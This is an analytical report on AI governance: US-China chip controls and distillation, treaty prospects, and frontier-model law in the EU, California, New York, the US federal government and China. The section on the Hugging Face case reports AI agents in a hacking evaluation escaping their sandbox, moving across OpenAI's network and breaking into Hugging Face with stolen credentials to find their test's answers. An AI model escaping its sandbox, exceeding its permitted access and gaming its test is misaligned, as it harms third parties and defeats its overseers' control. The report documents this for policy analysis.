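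In effect, the rule slows only China's AI development. Its supporters can argue that a longer American lead makes it safer for American companies to slow down too, and gives Washington something to offer in a negotiation. Enforcement might also produce records of who rents large numbers of chips, which inspectors would need under a treaty. But Asia Times reports a consensus among Chinese commentators that more curbs will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Foreigners would find a separate Chinese chip industry much harder to monitor than purchases from Nvidia, so the controls could gradually make a limit harder to verify.

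The two governments also dispute distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict it. Chinese officials defended it in July as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

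If the American official is right, the case against slowing down is weaker. Developers who depend on copying can catch up with the leader but can't easily overtake it, so an American slowdown would slow them too. This makes Washington's complaint about copying hard to reconcile with its fear that China would win if America paused. If distillation is only one factor, however, Chinese companies could use an American slowdown to move ahead. Distillation would also complicate a treaty, because it can make a model more capable than its training compute would suggest.

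### China's proposed organisation

China's main institutional proposal is a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would help developing countries use AI and would coordinate national policies and technical standards. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where China wants it to have its headquarters. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

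These aims match what the Group of 77 and many other governments ask for at the UN. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly from the Global South, at the same conference in July 2026. These partners have not necessarily joined the organisation, so the figure is a better measure of interest than of membership. It is still unclear how far the organisation has moved from a proposal to a working body with a charter and agreed members.

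The original proposal would not limit the most capable models. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it offers access to technology without asking for restraint in return. China could later require restraint as a condition of access, and an organisation with many members would then have real influence over which AI systems its members buy. But the United States probably would not trust a body based in Shanghai to inspect Chinese companies.

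### A step towards a treaty, or a replacement for one

The incident channel has drawn comparisons with the Cold War "red telephone", and nuclear history gives some support to the hope that it will lead to a treaty. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. The hotline had no fixed duties at first, but in 1971 the two governments promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war.

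However, the hotline probably didn't cause the test ban. Both followed the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened the two governments. The ban covered only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could largely detect by itself. It left out underground tests because the two governments could not agree on inspections. A training run inside a data centre is more like an underground test, because it is hard for another country to detect without inspections.

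Talks could change whether restraint or racing is the better choice. In the trust dilemma, restraint is better when the shared loss times the probability that the other side restrains itself is more than 1. If Washington puts the loss at 3 and the probability of Chinese restraint at 30%, the product is 0.9, so it races. If the dialogue raises that probability to 40%, the product becomes 1.2 and restraint is better. Even without any increase in trust, the product would also reach 1.2 if Chinese and American scientists persuaded Washington that the loss would be 4.

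A hotline might have the opposite effect, because it makes a race less dangerous. If Washington starts at 40% and the hotline reduces the expected loss from 3 to 2.4, the product falls from 1.2 to 0.96, and racing becomes the better choice again. A hotline is still worth having because it reduces accidental wars, but safety measures like this can remove some of the pressure for a treaty.

The American government has made clear that it doesn't want the talks to lead to a treaty. Michael Kratsios wrote after the summit that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control" for the technology. Stan reports that Washington has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. Under the present administration, the dialogue looks more like a replacement for a treaty than a first step toward one. It could still lead to a treaty under a later government or after a frightening incident, and in either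 case officials who already knew their counterparts would have a head start.

The channel was also easy to agree on because it requires so little:

| | Incident channel | Verified limit on training |
|---|---|---|
| What the two must define | An incident, which they have not yet done publicly | A threshold and a way to measure training against it |
| When information passes | After something has gone wrong | Before and during large training runs |
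| Who has to cooperate | A few officials | AI companies, data centres and chipmakers |
| What the other side can check | Only what it can find out for itself | Chips, power use and training records |
| What each side gives up | Very little | Some secrecy, and perhaps its lead |

A government's willingness to set up the channel is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a limit. A better test would be whether it accepts a duty to announce large training runs in advance, which Scher and colleagues suggest as an intermediate stage. This duty would require no foreign inspectors, and satellites could show whether a data centre big enough for the announced run existed.

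Even that would require each government to know what its own companies were training. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six American AI companies signed an accord with Trump on 29 September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Under a voluntary accord, a company could refuse to tell the president about its training runs, so he could not credibly promise Beijing advance notice of them.

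## National and regional law on the most capable models

Governments usually need a law requiring developers to tell them what they are training. By December 2026 the European Union and California had laws in force for the most capable models, and New York's was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. China regulated AI services for the public, while the US federal government relied mostly on requests and export controls. Much of what the expert studies recommended on testing and reporting is now law in at least one jurisdiction. None of these jurisdictions requires a developer to get permission before training a frontier model.

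### The European Union's duties

The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sets basic duties for general-purpose models and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk", roughly those as capable as the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is just as capable. Crossing the EU threshold triggers only duties, whereas MIRI's draft treaty would impose a ban at a tenth of that compute.

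Suppose a company in San Francisco plans a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wants to sell the model in Europe. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55* and related provisions, it must:

- notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of learning that the run will pass the threshold
- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find its faults
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents
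- protect the model against theft and misuse

The duty to notify resembles the advance notice of training runs that Scher and colleagues suggest as a step towards a treaty, but companies notify only the European Commission, which has no duty to tell China or anyone else. The Commission can also demand information from American companies that the US government has no general law to obtain.

The Act doesn't specify how thorough an evaluation must be. A voluntary code of practice fills in the detail, and companies that follow it can more easily show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, so it has to show the AI Office that it complies in some other way. The code calls for independent outside evaluators in many cases and gives companies two to fifteen days to report an incident, depending on the harm.

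According to EUbusiness, these duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, and models already on the market before the duties applied have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, so there is little evidence yet of how it will use them.

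In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. One change makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of any AI system whose provider also developed the underlying model, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains. OpenAI would therefore answer to one office for a chatbot built on its own model, instead of to regulators in 27 countries.

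The amendments also postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). One of these duties is to let a human overseer interrupt the system with a stop button or similar control. This is the closest EU law comes to the off-switch that the Delphi panel rated above every other rule, though it applies to particular uses of AI and not to frontier models as such.

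### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to Goodwin (2025), they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model, including any role outsiders played in the assessments.

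*SB 53* also requires large developers to send California confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. This partly closes the loophole for internal use that OpenBrain exploits in the scenario "AI 2027", because state officials would at least receive the company's own risk assessment.

Under California's SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That is a small penalty for a company with revenue of $25 billion a year, which takes in $1 million about every 21 minutes. The law may still work through publicity, because journalists, investors and prosecutors can compare a company's conduct with its published framework.

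California legislators had earlier passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required independent audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. An earlier version of SB 53 also required annual third-party audits, according to LegiPlex, but the final law does not.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments, which she signed in March 2026. The amendments replaced New York's definition of a large developer with California's and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The final law leaves out third-party audits, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes, and private citizens can't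 sue under it.

New York is stricter in two respects. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, and the state's financial regulator can write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This rulemaking power could matter more than the fines, because the regulator may be able to tighten some requirements without new legislation.

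The threshold in both states is a problem because, by Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models of 2026 stayed below it. Unless another provision covers them, these models are not frontier models under either state's law, though many probably exceed the EU's lower threshold. California's technology department can recommend a new definition, but the legislature would have to adopt it.

The federal government might also override the states. In December 2025 Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but Congress can override one. Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft bill that would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

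### Federal licensing in all but name

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The test covers only cyber abilities, so the scheme could miss a model that was dangerous mainly for its knowledge of biology.

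The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. American law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the ban extended to Anthropic's noncitizen employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone (Fortune, 2026). It restored global access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that officials had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

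On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing, since OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that displeased the government. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the political right, reached the same conclusion in June.

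The comparison with formal licensing is largely right for releases. Two leading companies kept models from the public until the government was satisfied, and a formal licence would have had the same effect. The comparison is weaker for development, because the order doesn't require permission to train a model or use it internally. Two cases within a month also can't show whether the government will treat every later model the same way.

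A proper licensing law would tell developers which test they had to pass and let them appeal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in August but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy to obtain information about the framework. In October, Conner (2026) noted in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

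The secrecy is a problem for the Delphi study's scheme, in which a UN agency would certify national licensing, because the agency couldn't certify a procedure it couldn't read. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review. An international body could examine such a law.

### China's filing rules

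China comes closest to requiring permission before release. Its Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities if the services they offer the public could influence opinion. In practice, a company cannot launch until the regulator accepts its filing.

The tests are mainly about content. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers were to draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank and get acceptable answers at least 90% of the time. The standard covered risks including subversion, discrimination, commercial violations and unreliable answers. A model could pass these tests and still be able to hack a power station. The Interim Measures also exempt research and internal use that don't provide a service to the Chinese public, so a laboratory could develop AGI without filing anything under them.

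Since September 2025, Chinese services have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video with a hidden mark in the file's metadata and, in many cases, a visible one. The Delphi study recommended a similar rule for AGI's output. The EU also requires chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with AI, so governments have widely adopted this recommendation.

China has guidance on frontier risks but little binding law. Version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, warns that people could lose control of AI. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 call for better monitoring of AI risks but set no limit on a model's capabilities. A future Chinese government could add a rule for frontier models to the filing system fairly quickly, since officials can already delay a launch.

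### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, adopted a framework convention on AI in May 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign, but China has not. The convention needs five ratifications, including three by Council members, to enter into force, and had not done so by the end of 2025.

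Negotiators wrote the convention in about two years, whereas Glenn expected an AGI treaty and its machinery to take ten or twenty. They were quick partly because they left difficult matters to each country. Governments must apply the convention to their own use of AI, but can choose how to address risks from private companies. They may exempt national security, and the convention doesn't cover defence. Parties must also consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but they don't have to impose one. The text sets no threshold for capability or compute. Negotiators could probably write a framework convention for AGI just as quickly if it demanded as little.

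### What happens after harm: the Hugging Face case

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models escaped their test environment, which could reach the internet only through a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved between machines on OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access, and guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers to their test. They then broke into Hugging Face, partly with stolen credentials.

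Hugging Face stopped the attack itself. OpenAI did not notice the attack until well afterward, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The attackers had reached five customer datasets.

KQED reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state, because the law covers incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm and excludes safety evaluations of this kind. But the law also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, except in evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to elicit hacking, so the exclusion may not apply. Even then, the state would have to show that the deception revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The reporting duty is a poor warning system because so much of it is open to dispute.

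On 16 November California sued OpenAI under laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, both much older than laws on AI. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state wants penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants.

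The size of the penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. Counting 80 incidents once against each defendant would bring the total to $400,000, while counting a million misled customers instead would bring it to $5 billion. The state is also asking the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. An order to change its practices could matter most, because a judge could in effect set safety rules for one company that legislators have not set for the industry.

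Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major laboratory has identified. The spokesperson added that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. If other laboratories do have the same problem, that supports a general rule but is a weak defence for OpenAI. No court has decided the case.

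The threat of liability can change a developer's behavior before a court rules. OpenAI announced in August that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. Lawsuits were probably only part of the reason, since the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public and several states were already asking questions.

Ordinary compensation would do less, because victims can claim only for the damage they suffered. The break-in did little economic damage, so compensation would be small even though a more capable swarm might have done enormous harm. After a real catastrophe, the damage could exceed everything the company owned, or leave nobody to sue. Liability also depends on tracing the harm to its source, and Hugging Face had stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

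Claims across borders would be even harder. Under a 1972 convention, states are liable for damage their space objects do on Earth, and the Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million after a nuclear-powered satellite crashed there in 1978. No comparable treaty covers AI agents. If a swarm of AI agents from California shut down a Kenyan hospital, the hospital would probably have to sue the company behind them.

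### Five recommendations compared

Experts and treaty drafters have repeatedly proposed the five measures below. The table shows what the law required in early December 2026 and includes New York's rules for 2027.

| | EU | California | New York | US federal | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prior licence** | No, only notification | No | No | Not in law, but officials have held up releases | Filing before a public launch, none for training |
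| **Independent audit** | Only in the voluntary code, with exceptions | No, but developers must describe outsiders' role | No | Voluntary testing by the government | Security assessment, mainly of content |
| **Shutdown ability** | For high-risk systems, from 2027 | No | No | No | No, but regulators can suspend a service |
| **Incident reporting** | Serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours | No general duty | Illegal content and cybersecurity incidents |
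| **Liability** | Fines, and product liability for software from 9 December 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation, plus general law | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, plus general law | General law | General law and administrative penalties |

Incident reporting has advanced furthest, probably because it costs companies little and doesn't delay a product. No jurisdiction in the table has a shutdown requirement specifically for frontier models, which is surprising given the support for shutdown in the Delphi study and the Paris Call. The Center for American Progress mentions an AI Kill Switch Act among recent bills in Congress.

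There is no evidence that the drafters of any of these laws relied on the Millennium Project's studies, and for some laws the dates nearly rule it out. China issued its Interim Measures a month before the Millennium Project published its interviews. EU negotiators agreed on the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023, while the Delphi survey was still open, and the Council of Europe's negotiators finished their text a month before the survey's results came out.

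California and New York legislated later, but their laws have other known sources. SB 53 adopts parts of a report by a California expert group, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). An analysis by the California Legislature lists the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's sponsors. New York then copied much of California's approach.

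However, Yoshua Bengio contributed to Glenn's interviews and later helped lead the drafting of the EU code's safety rules. Those rules also resemble the practices that scored highest in the 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues. Neither fact shows that a study changed a law, because companies were already testing models for dangerous abilities and Bengio had made his views public in many other places.

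### How one jurisdiction's law acts abroad

The AI Act applies to anyone who puts AI on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as Cooley explains. An American developer can follow the rules everywhere, make a separate European version, or stay out of Europe. Training a second frontier model would be very expensive, so a developer that trains its model to refuse help with biological weapons because of EU law will probably sell the same model in Brazil and Japan. But it has no need to send Brazil the reports it gives the AI Office. Making market access depend on EU rules is therefore more effective at spreading safety features than at giving other governments information.

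The EU AI Act has less effect on work that never reaches a customer. A company that doesn't sell in Europe has no obligations to the AI Office, and a company that sells an older model there but uses its best model only for research may have few obligations for the best model.

American export controls also affect other countries, but they do so by withholding a product. If the US government had kept its June ban in place, officials at the EU's AI Office could not have tested Fable 5 either, because they are foreign nationals. The EU could have punished Anthropic by excluding the model from its market, but the US ban had already made it unavailable there.

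Smaller countries have less bargaining power. A parliament could copy the EU's duties, perhaps using the model legislation that Glenn wants the Inter-Parliamentary Union to write. But a developer that disliked the law could leave a market of five million people and lose little. Several such countries would have more bargaining power if they adopted the same law and agreed to exclude the same models.
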